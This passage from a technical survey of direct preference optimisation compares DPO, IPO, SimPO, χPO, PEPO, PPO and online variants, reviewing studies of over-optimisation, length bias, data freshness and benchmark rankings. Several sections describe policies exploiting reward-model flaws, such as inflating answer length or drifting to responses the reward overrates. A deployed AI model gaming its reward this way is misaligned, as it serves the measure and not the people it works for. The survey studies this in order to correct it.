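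That advantage conflicts with the earlier study. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, Lin and colleagues found that Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 72% after training on UltraFeedback, while the explicit model scored 83%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward did better, with 74% against 62%. They also found a much smaller gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, perhaps because they had tuned both methods for accuracy on that dataset. There is good evidence that implicit rewards are fragile, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the training data and probably on the settings.

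### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in a set-up where a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. A second reward model learned from its labels, and the researchers tracked the gold score while optimising against the second model. For reinforcement learning, their curve is

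$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}$$

where $R$ is the gain in quality over the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. With positive $b$, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$. The peak therefore comes at about 14% of the KL divergence at which all the gains have disappeared.

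Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve for direct methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so it stops increasing the margin once $m$ reaches 1. For each model and loss, they tried seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

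Win rates rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. In runs with a weak constraint, the best results usually came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data (about 23,000 pairs). After that, the policy kept moving away from the reference model while its summaries got worse. No pair had yet been repeated, so repetition can't explain the decline.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately and reached much higher KL divergences than the others under the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. The IPO result fits the argument that a finite target margin restrains the policy, although $\beta$ doesn't mean quite the same thing in different losses. DPO and SLiC performed about equally. In runs with Gemma-2-2B on Helpful and Harmless, performance also rose and then fell.

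The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this formula. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of around 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring runs mean little.

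In RLHF, over-optimisation happens when the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. DPO doesn't search for responses this way, but its loss allows the policy to give almost any probability to a response missing from the preference data, as the earlier coverage example showed.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied where the probability goes using a toy problem in which a small network makes a few three-way choices in a row. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences of choices, then trained it on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The results varied a lot between runs, as expected when the loss doesn't determine which of the unseen sequences gain probability.

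They also propose an explanation based on token values, which depend on continuations that may never appear in the data. Suppose every continuation is really worth 0, but the policy implicitly assigns a value of 1 to one that has a 1% probability under the reference model. By the earlier token-value formula, this mistake adds 0.02 to the preceding token's value at $\beta = 1$ but 0.54 at $\beta = 0.1$. A low $\beta$ therefore lets a mistake about a rare continuation spread to the values of earlier tokens. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it in isolation.

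The decline is hard to detect from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward accuracy was clearly related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy seemed weakly related to it, but only because larger models did better on both. Win rates rose and then fell as preferred responses became less likely. Developers therefore need to evaluate samples from several checkpoints to find the best checkpoint.

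### Longer and longer answers

Length is the most closely measured form of over-optimisation in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets where preferred responses were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Helpful and Harmless, and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

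DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the policy can favour long responses through a small change at each position, such as a lower probability of stopping. When the longer response in a pair is preferred, each of its extra tokens makes the policy more likely to continue. Lowering the probability of the shorter response also makes the policy less likely to stop where that response stopped.

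Even a very weak learned preference for length can make responses much longer. Suppose the reference model stops with probability 1/80 after each token, so its responses average 80 tokens, and the learned reward rises by 0.001 per token. A response that is 4 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one then has a 50.1% chance of winning, a bias nobody would notice in the data. But the best policy for this reward multiplies the probability of an $n$-token response by a factor proportional to $e^{0.001n/\beta}$. The average length rises to 95 tokens at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 388 at $\beta = 0.1$. An explicit reward model with the same bias would have the same effect in RLHF.

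Park and colleagues also found that a lower $\beta$ produced longer answers. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own responses. They conclude that the policy exploits a length bias that appears only outside the training data. Part of this correlation would arise even if nothing in training favoured length, because each token's log-ratio is positive on average in text the policy generates, so longer responses tend to have higher implicit rewards.

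Their remedy subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in RLHF's objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Repeating DPO's derivation gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The $\alpha|y_w|$ term penalises length despite its plus sign, because the loss attributes part of the preference for a longer response to its length, which leaves the policy less to learn from that pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair's initial gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

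The penalty kept answers close to the length of the SFT model's. With $\beta$ unchanged, it made no significant difference to win rates, even though the GPT-4 judge tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues report larger gains, of nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, when they compare runs with similar answer lengths. The unpenalised runs in that comparison needed a high $\beta$ to keep their answers short, which also restricted everything else they could learn.

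The penalty also changed the course of training on Helpful and Harmless. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence increased. The run with the penalty improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at less than 40% of the KL divergence and little more than half the length. This suggests that the early peak in the original DPO experiments came partly from answers quickly getting longer, which made the judge more likely to pick them.

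Controlling length doesn't prevent over-optimisation in general. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the same penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, win rates still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and they suspect the penalty may have made the decline worse. SimPO's division by length also reduces the incentive to write longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies the likelihoods in DPO's loss and reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter.

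### Losses that build in caution

A simple precaution is to adjust $\beta$ for each pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a higher $\beta$ for pairs whose labels seem confusing, so that the policy changes less to fit them.

Research on reinforcement learning from fixed data offers a more general principle, known as pessimism. If the data say little about a response, the policy should assume that it may be bad. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to achieve this. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which, apart from constants, is

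$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the KL penalty is $6.9\beta$, while the chi-squared penalty is proportional to $1{,}000\beta$.

This quantity also limits how much damage an inaccurate reward can do. If $e(y)$ is the error in the reward for a response, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

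$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}$$

If the reward's typical error on the reference model's responses is 0.1, its average error on the policy's responses is at most 0.2 when $C^\pi$ is 4, but could reach 1 when $C^\pi$ is 100. Penalising $C^\pi$ therefore keeps the policy to responses on which the reward is still reliable.

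The resulting method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in DPO's loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability. It also clips the margin to a fixed range. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, in which case DPO's derivation fails.

The added caution can make good answers much less frequent. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are good, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The table shows how often the best policy gives a good answer.

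| $\beta$ | KL penalty only (DPO) | KL and chi-squared penalties (χPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 93% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, χPO misses most of the possible improvement when the reward is accurate, but avoids most of the harm when answers look good only because of an error in the reward. Lowering $\beta$ recovers the improvement but removes the protection.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true reward compared with any other policy $\pi^\dagger$ is at most of the order

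$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\dagger}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $R$ the largest possible reward, $V$ a limit on differences in implicit reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the network can express, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The important term is $C^{\pi^\dagger}$, because it means the data need to cover only the comparison policy, whereas DPO's guarantee requires them to cover every policy the network can express.

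The guarantee assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the responses came from the reference model and that the network can express the best policy. The factor $e^{2R}$ also grows quickly, from 7.4 for a maximum reward of 1 to about 22,000 for a maximum of 5. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities unknown in advance, although a choice that doesn't need them gives a slightly weaker guarantee. When no set of scores can explain the preferences, provably no method can offer a guarantee of this kind. The experiments compare χPO with DPO only on TL;DR summaries, so the case for using it on modern chat models is mainly theoretical.

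They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't provide the same protection in general. Existing guarantees for that approach require the set of policies the network can express to be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of any two policies in the set. Real language models don't satisfy this. An SFT term can still help in practice, as it did in the refusal experiment.

Another approach brings back the reward model. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, propose distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. In its simplest form, distilling a reward model $r_\phi$ into a policy means minimising

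$$\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) - \big[r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

The target is finite even when every label for a pair agrees, so the margin does not grow without limit. The reward model can also label new pairs without more human work. But the policy copies the reward model's mistakes, and developers again have to train a separate network. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that the theoretical guarantee by Fisch and colleagues needs restrictive assumptions about the set of policies.

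*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which avoids a separate reward model by training several policies. PEPO divides the preference data into non-overlapping subsets, trains one policy on each with a loss similar to DPO's, and combines the policies according to the worst case. Policies trained on different data should agree about responses the data cover well and disagree about the rest. If three policies gave an unfamiliar response implicit rewards of 4, 0 and −1, for example, a worst-case rule would use −1, while the average would be 1 and still favour the response.

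PEPO's guarantee, like χPO's, depends on how well the data cover a single good policy, and it doesn't require knowing the distribution that produced the data. Barla and colleagues prove it only for the tabular setting, where every response to every prompt has its own parameter, unlike in a language model. They also report good practical performance, but policies that start from the same SFT model may make the same mistakes. Each policy also learns from only a fraction of the pairs, which is a disadvantage when labels are scarce.

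## Training on fixed data or on fresh samples: DPO against PPO and online methods

Most remedies for over-optimisation change DPO's loss. Another option is to keep the loss and train the policy on responses it has just generated. Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually vary both the loss and the data, because PPO has a different loss and also learns from fresh samples. If PPO does better, either difference could be the reason.

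### Combinations of loss and data

DPO's loss needs labelled pairs, but it can be computed on responses from any source. Iterated DPO, which Lin and colleagues used in their tests of the implicit reward, trains in rounds on newly labelled responses from the policy. Each round starts from the latest policy, which usually also becomes the reference model. Fully online DPO collects new responses for every update.

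Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place these variants on one scale. They generate responses with a separate copy of the policy, which they replace with the latest version every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s=1$, offline if they never replace the copy, and what they call semi-online in between.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses each response's reward minus the group's average as its advantage. It therefore needs no value network but otherwise works much like PPO.

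| Method | Loss | Source of responses | Labeller during training | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | DPO | Fixed dataset | No | No |
| Iterated DPO | DPO | Policy from the previous round | Yes | No |
| Semi-online DPO | DPO | Recent copy of the policy | Yes | No |
| Online DPO | DPO | Current policy | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Policy gradient | Current policy | Yes | No |
| PPO | Policy gradient | Current policy | Yes | Yes |

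Suppose a policy attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and learns from all eight. Online DPO typically picks one correct and one wrong attempt and discards the rest. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, neither method learns anything from the problem.

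The main drawback of replacing offline data with fresh samples is that the new responses need a labeller. People are too slow to judge responses inside a training loop, so the labeller is usually a reward model. Online DPO then needs the separate reward model and the sampling that DPO removed. Of the parts PPO uses, it omits only the value network, which GRPO also omits. For tasks with checkable answers, a program can label the responses, but then PPO and GRPO don't need a reward model either.

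### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues followed their theoretical argument about responses missing from the data with experiments on dialogue and programming. The dialogue models were based on Llama-2-7B and the programming models on Code Llama. On the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a reward model not used in training scored the responses. The SafeRLHF dataset has separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and the helpfulness scores are relative to a model released with it. APPS and CodeContests consist of programming problems with test cases.

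| Task and measure | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, 7B model | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory problems, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
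| APPS, competition problems, 34B model | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO did best in most but not all rows of Xu and colleagues' results, although they claim that it surpassed the other methods in every case. On dialogue, iterated DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds, closed about three-fifths of the gap in reward between offline DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to offline DPO's by 42% to 30%, and to iterated DPO's by 36% to 28%; the rest were ties.

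The safety runs show how much offline DPO depends on a match between the model and the data. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the trained model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original model without any of these steps. After two rounds, iterated DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

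The results on code are more surprising, because iterated DPO made the models worse even though test cases labelled the programs almost perfectly. The choice of pairs may be one reason. For many APPS problems, none of the model's five attempts was correct, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, and only the rejected response was a fresh sample. On CodeContests, offline DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and within one epoch the model was writing meaningless fragments. Likelihood displacement could explain this, but the experiments don't test for it.

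PPO needed careful tuning to do this well. The researchers added three changes one after another, and the table shows the 34-billion-parameter model's results on introductory APPS problems and the 7-billion-parameter dialogue model's reward at each stage.

| Training | APPS, introductory | Helpful and Harmless, reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
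| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 0.718 |

Normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale, which keeps a few extreme rewards from dominating the update. The moving reference model is a slowly updated average of the policy's recent parameters, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to the SFT model throughout training. On code, PPO without these changes would have looked far worse than SFT. On dialogue, the changes made little difference, and even basic PPO beat both kinds of DPO. A weak PPO baseline can therefore determine which method wins on a hard task, so there is reason for caution about results like those in the original DPO paper. Xu and colleagues may also have favoured PPO by tuning it more thoroughly than DPO.

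Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods on a wider range of skills. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO learned from the same pairs as PPO's reward model, and PPO generated new responses to the same prompts. The first two columns of figures give average scores on 11 benchmarks, and the others show PPO's lead over DPO in points.

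| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

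PPO was ahead on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 54.7 to 61.0. Coding was the only skill in the table on which PPO led on every dataset. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO made the model much less safe. PPO models were also far more likely to reason step by step on maths problems, which may account for some of the gains in reasoning.

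Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58 but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Using the 70-billion-parameter reward model with prompts from GSM8K's own training set raised the GSM8K score from 46 after SFT to 62. PPO could use those prompts without preference labels, which offline DPO can't do. The results were similar on Llama-3-8B, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better on this model, but PPO has the higher averages in their results.

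### Changing only the data

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss for both online and offline training to test whether PPO's advantage comes from its data or its loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on fresh responses, labelled by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same pairs. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

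The researchers compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because a policy can score higher simply by moving further from it. Online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and for Anthropic's helpfulness data. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for it but only one setting for online training.

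They then tested five possible explanations. The first was that online training covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 at the standard settings, and trained a new policy on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, because the starting model and the updates were the same. Shuffling the pairs lightly did no harm, but shuffling them more heavily removed most of the advantage, even though the policy was still trained on the same responses and labels.

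The order probably matters because a pair is most useful when the policy might write one of the two responses. If an untrained policy starts with a pair from late in the run, both responses may be so unlikely that changing their relative odds hardly affects what the policy writes.

The second explanation was that the fixed responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues took new pairs from the final online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, even if the responses were worse.

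The third was that offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad ones. On the training pairs, they were up to about 70% accurate, compared with 70–90% for the preference model. But among offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Online policies ranked the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better responses.

The form of the loss or the size of the policy could still have explained the gap. Replacing IPO with plain SFT on the better of two responses left a gap on most tasks. The gap narrowed only slowly when the policy was scaled up to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

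The evidence against the first explanation is weaker than the main result suggests. On Chatbot Arena data, training on shuffled online pairs worked almost as well as online training, and with the SFT loss it generally worked equally well. The gap also narrowed on two of the three tasks as the policies grew. A wide range of responses may therefore be enough for some losses and for larger models. But collecting the pairs requires a complete online run, so using them doesn't avoid online training in practice.

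### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues tested a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often it wrote new responses during training. For chat, they took prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and used Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, to label the responses. For maths, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer. The offline runs used responses from the starting model, labelled in the same way, so they were not at a disadvantage from using other models' responses or a weaker labeller.

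The table combines separate runs for maths and chat. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
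| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On maths, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500. The differences between the methods with fresh samples were within the noise, and responses could be up to 100 updates old ($s=100$) without measurable loss. On chat, $s=100$ made training unstable, and offline DPO achieved about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO and online DPO each won on one of the two chat benchmarks, though an older GPT-4 judge favoured online DPO on both.

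These results suggest that the data matter more than the choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's. But the chat comparison may exaggerate the benefit of fresh samples. The runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through them up to 47 times, so offline DPO trained on the same pairs repeatedly while the online methods trained on new responses in each pass. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from repetition, but they did not test offline DPO with a larger set of pairs.

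The maths results seem to conflict with the failure of iterated DPO on code. Both studies had nearly perfect labels, but when none of the model's attempts at a problem was correct, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the problem, whereas Xu and colleagues inserted a solution from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues also refreshed the responses more often and started from a stronger model. Any of these differences could explain the different results, and no experiment has tested them separately.

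Semi-online training lets the machines that generate responses prepare many batches in parallel between refreshes, because they don't have to wait for the machines that train the policy. This matters most for large models, where generating responses takes a lot of compute.

Training on fresh samples also reduced likelihood displacement. The log-probability of preferred responses did not fall much in the maths runs, and adding an SFT term brought no benefit. However, online training had other problems:

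- **Length.** Chat responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. On maths, responses could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell with them.
- **Variety.** In the maths runs with fresh samples, the policy became much more certain of each next token. Adding an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this.
- **Other skills.** Online DPO on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks together kept it at 57.3 and also gave slightly better chat results than training on chat alone.

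### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Online training does better than offline training in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, which is puzzling because both policies learned from the same original labels. A reward model can lose some of the information in those labels but can't add any, and neither can sampling from the policy.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must know which way to turn at every point.

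Suppose the maze's walls are known, there are 100 junctions with two ways to turn at each, and people want to reach one of ten possible exits. There are $2^{100}$ possible sets of turns but only ten possible rewards, so the reward model reduces the search to ten policies. Once the labels show which exit people want, a computer can work out the turns without further labels. Language models are in a similar position, because the effect of adding a token to a text is known exactly.

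Let $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ be the set of simple rewards. The policies worth considering are then

$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}) = \{\pi^*_r : r\in\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}\}$$

where $\pi^*_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$. RLHF searches only this set, while DPO searches every policy that the network can express. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a policy directly to the labels would give the same result as RLHF if the search could be restricted to this set and the network could express the policies involved. They know of no way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

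Reward models are often as large as policies, so they could learn equally complicated functions. The restriction therefore helps only if large networks tend to find simple functions when these fit the data, and learn them from fewer examples than complicated ones. There is considerable evidence for this tendency, but its cause is disputed.

DPO doesn't get this benefit, even though it also fits a reward, because learning a value for each token amounts to learning the policy.

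#### The tests

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries, using DPO's loss for both the offline and online versions. The offline version learned from human-labelled pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They sampled only once before each training run, so this was closer to a round of iterated DPO than to drawing new samples at every step.

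With the same starting model, settings and number of updates, the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. A further round with no new human labels also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. The loss and regularisation were the same, so neither can explain the difference by itself.

Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations for why fresh samples help. If the samples help by making optimisation easier, more of them should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. If reward models benefit from varied data in a way that policies can't, the advantage should disappear on a narrow dataset. The researchers built one from the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, and an online round still improved the offline DPO policy.

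The result of that second test doesn't fit their own explanation well. On the narrow dataset, an online round starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO, even though the reward model was just as separate from the policy as before, so its simplicity should still have helped. This fits better with the view that training pairs should come from the current policy, since here the offline pairs already did.

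Other results support this explanation. Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and were better at picking the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

The most direct tests used tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the summaries had only two words, so the policy had little to plan. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To score summaries, a judge would have to know the human summary for every prompt, and could then copy it. An online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about 1 point in the first test and did not improve the score in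 the second.

Swamy and colleagues predicted both results, but other explanations also fit them. A post has few sensible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset can cover most of what the policy might write. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to estimate how well a summary matched a text it wasn't given. Its labels may have been poor, and online training on poor labels shouldn't help whichever explanation is right.

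#### Conflicting evidence

The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The shuffled pairs included everything the online policy had generated, labelled by the preference model, so they contained what that model had learned. If narrowing the search were all that mattered, offline training on those pairs should have worked about as well as online training. On most tasks it didn't, so the timing of the samples probably matters too.

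In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues, the implicit reward was accurate even though writing a correct route was much harder than judging one. This challenges a different part of the argument, since reward models may be more accurate on summaries for another reason, such as being less sensitive to wording. But the policy couldn't write a correct route, which is consistent with the broader claim that learning to judge doesn't by itself teach a model to write.

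Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the other explanations may also contribute, and say only that they found the least evidence against their own. Two predictions that would test it further follow from their explanation. With enough labels, the advantage of online training should disappear, because the data would determine the policy directly. The gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes they tried, which they attribute to having far too few labels to reach that point. The advantage should also grow on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents, but they left testing this to future research.

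## How the direct methods compare with one another, and where they are used

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other direct methods, using the same four starting models and the same preference pairs for all nine. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for six of them. R-DPO is DPO with the length penalty that Park and colleagues proposed.

| Training | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
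|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO came first in every set-up, by 3.6 to 4.8 points. It also led on Arena-Hard in all but Mistral-7B Instruct, where CPO narrowly beat it with longer answers. The order of the lower-ranked methods depended on the model. IPO was the weakest of the six methods on both Mistral set-ups but beat KTO and ORPO on both Llama ones.

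Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but not equally. They trained each one for a single epoch with a batch size of 128 and tried the same four learning rates. They also searched two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO, four values of $\lambda$ for ORPO, and three values of $\beta$ for DPO and KTO. Their highest learning rate, $10^{-6}$, is a fifth of KTO's default, and they used a different optimiser from the original KTO runs, so the table may understate how well KTO can perform.

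The ranking is very different on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. On Mistral-7B Base, ORPO scored 42.2% and KTO 38.5%, up from 28.1% after SFT, while DPO and SimPO both fell to about 22%. ORPO also had the best GSM8K score of the six methods on both Llama set-ups, though not on Mistral-7B Instruct. Meng and colleagues suspect that ORPO's SFT term preserves mathematical ability. That can't be the full explanation, because KTO has no SFT term and improved almost as much on Mistral-7B Base.

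### Why papers rank the methods differently

Zhao and colleagues later repeated part of this comparison with nearly the same training setup. Both teams trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, using the reward model ArmoRM to rank the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Meng and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-70B as judge |
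|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 22.9 | – |
| IPO | 46.8 | 34.8 | 52.7 |
| KTO | 34.1 | 35.6 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 22.9 | 48.4 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 48.0 | 61.9 |

With the same judge, DPO, IPO and ORPO scored 10 to 15 points lower in the second study, while KTO scored slightly higher and moved from last place to third. The starting model also scored 3 points lower, so some of the gap must come from how the two teams generated or scored the answers. Tuning probably accounts for much of the rest. In the test described earlier, changing only the learning rate moved SimPO's win rate on this model by 15 points, which is as large as most of the differences between methods.

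The rankings also depend on which model is the judge. KTO moved slightly ahead of DPO when Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo. Without length control, SimPO led CPO by 6 points under GPT-4 Turbo but trailed it under Llama-3-70B, 54.2% to 54.8%.

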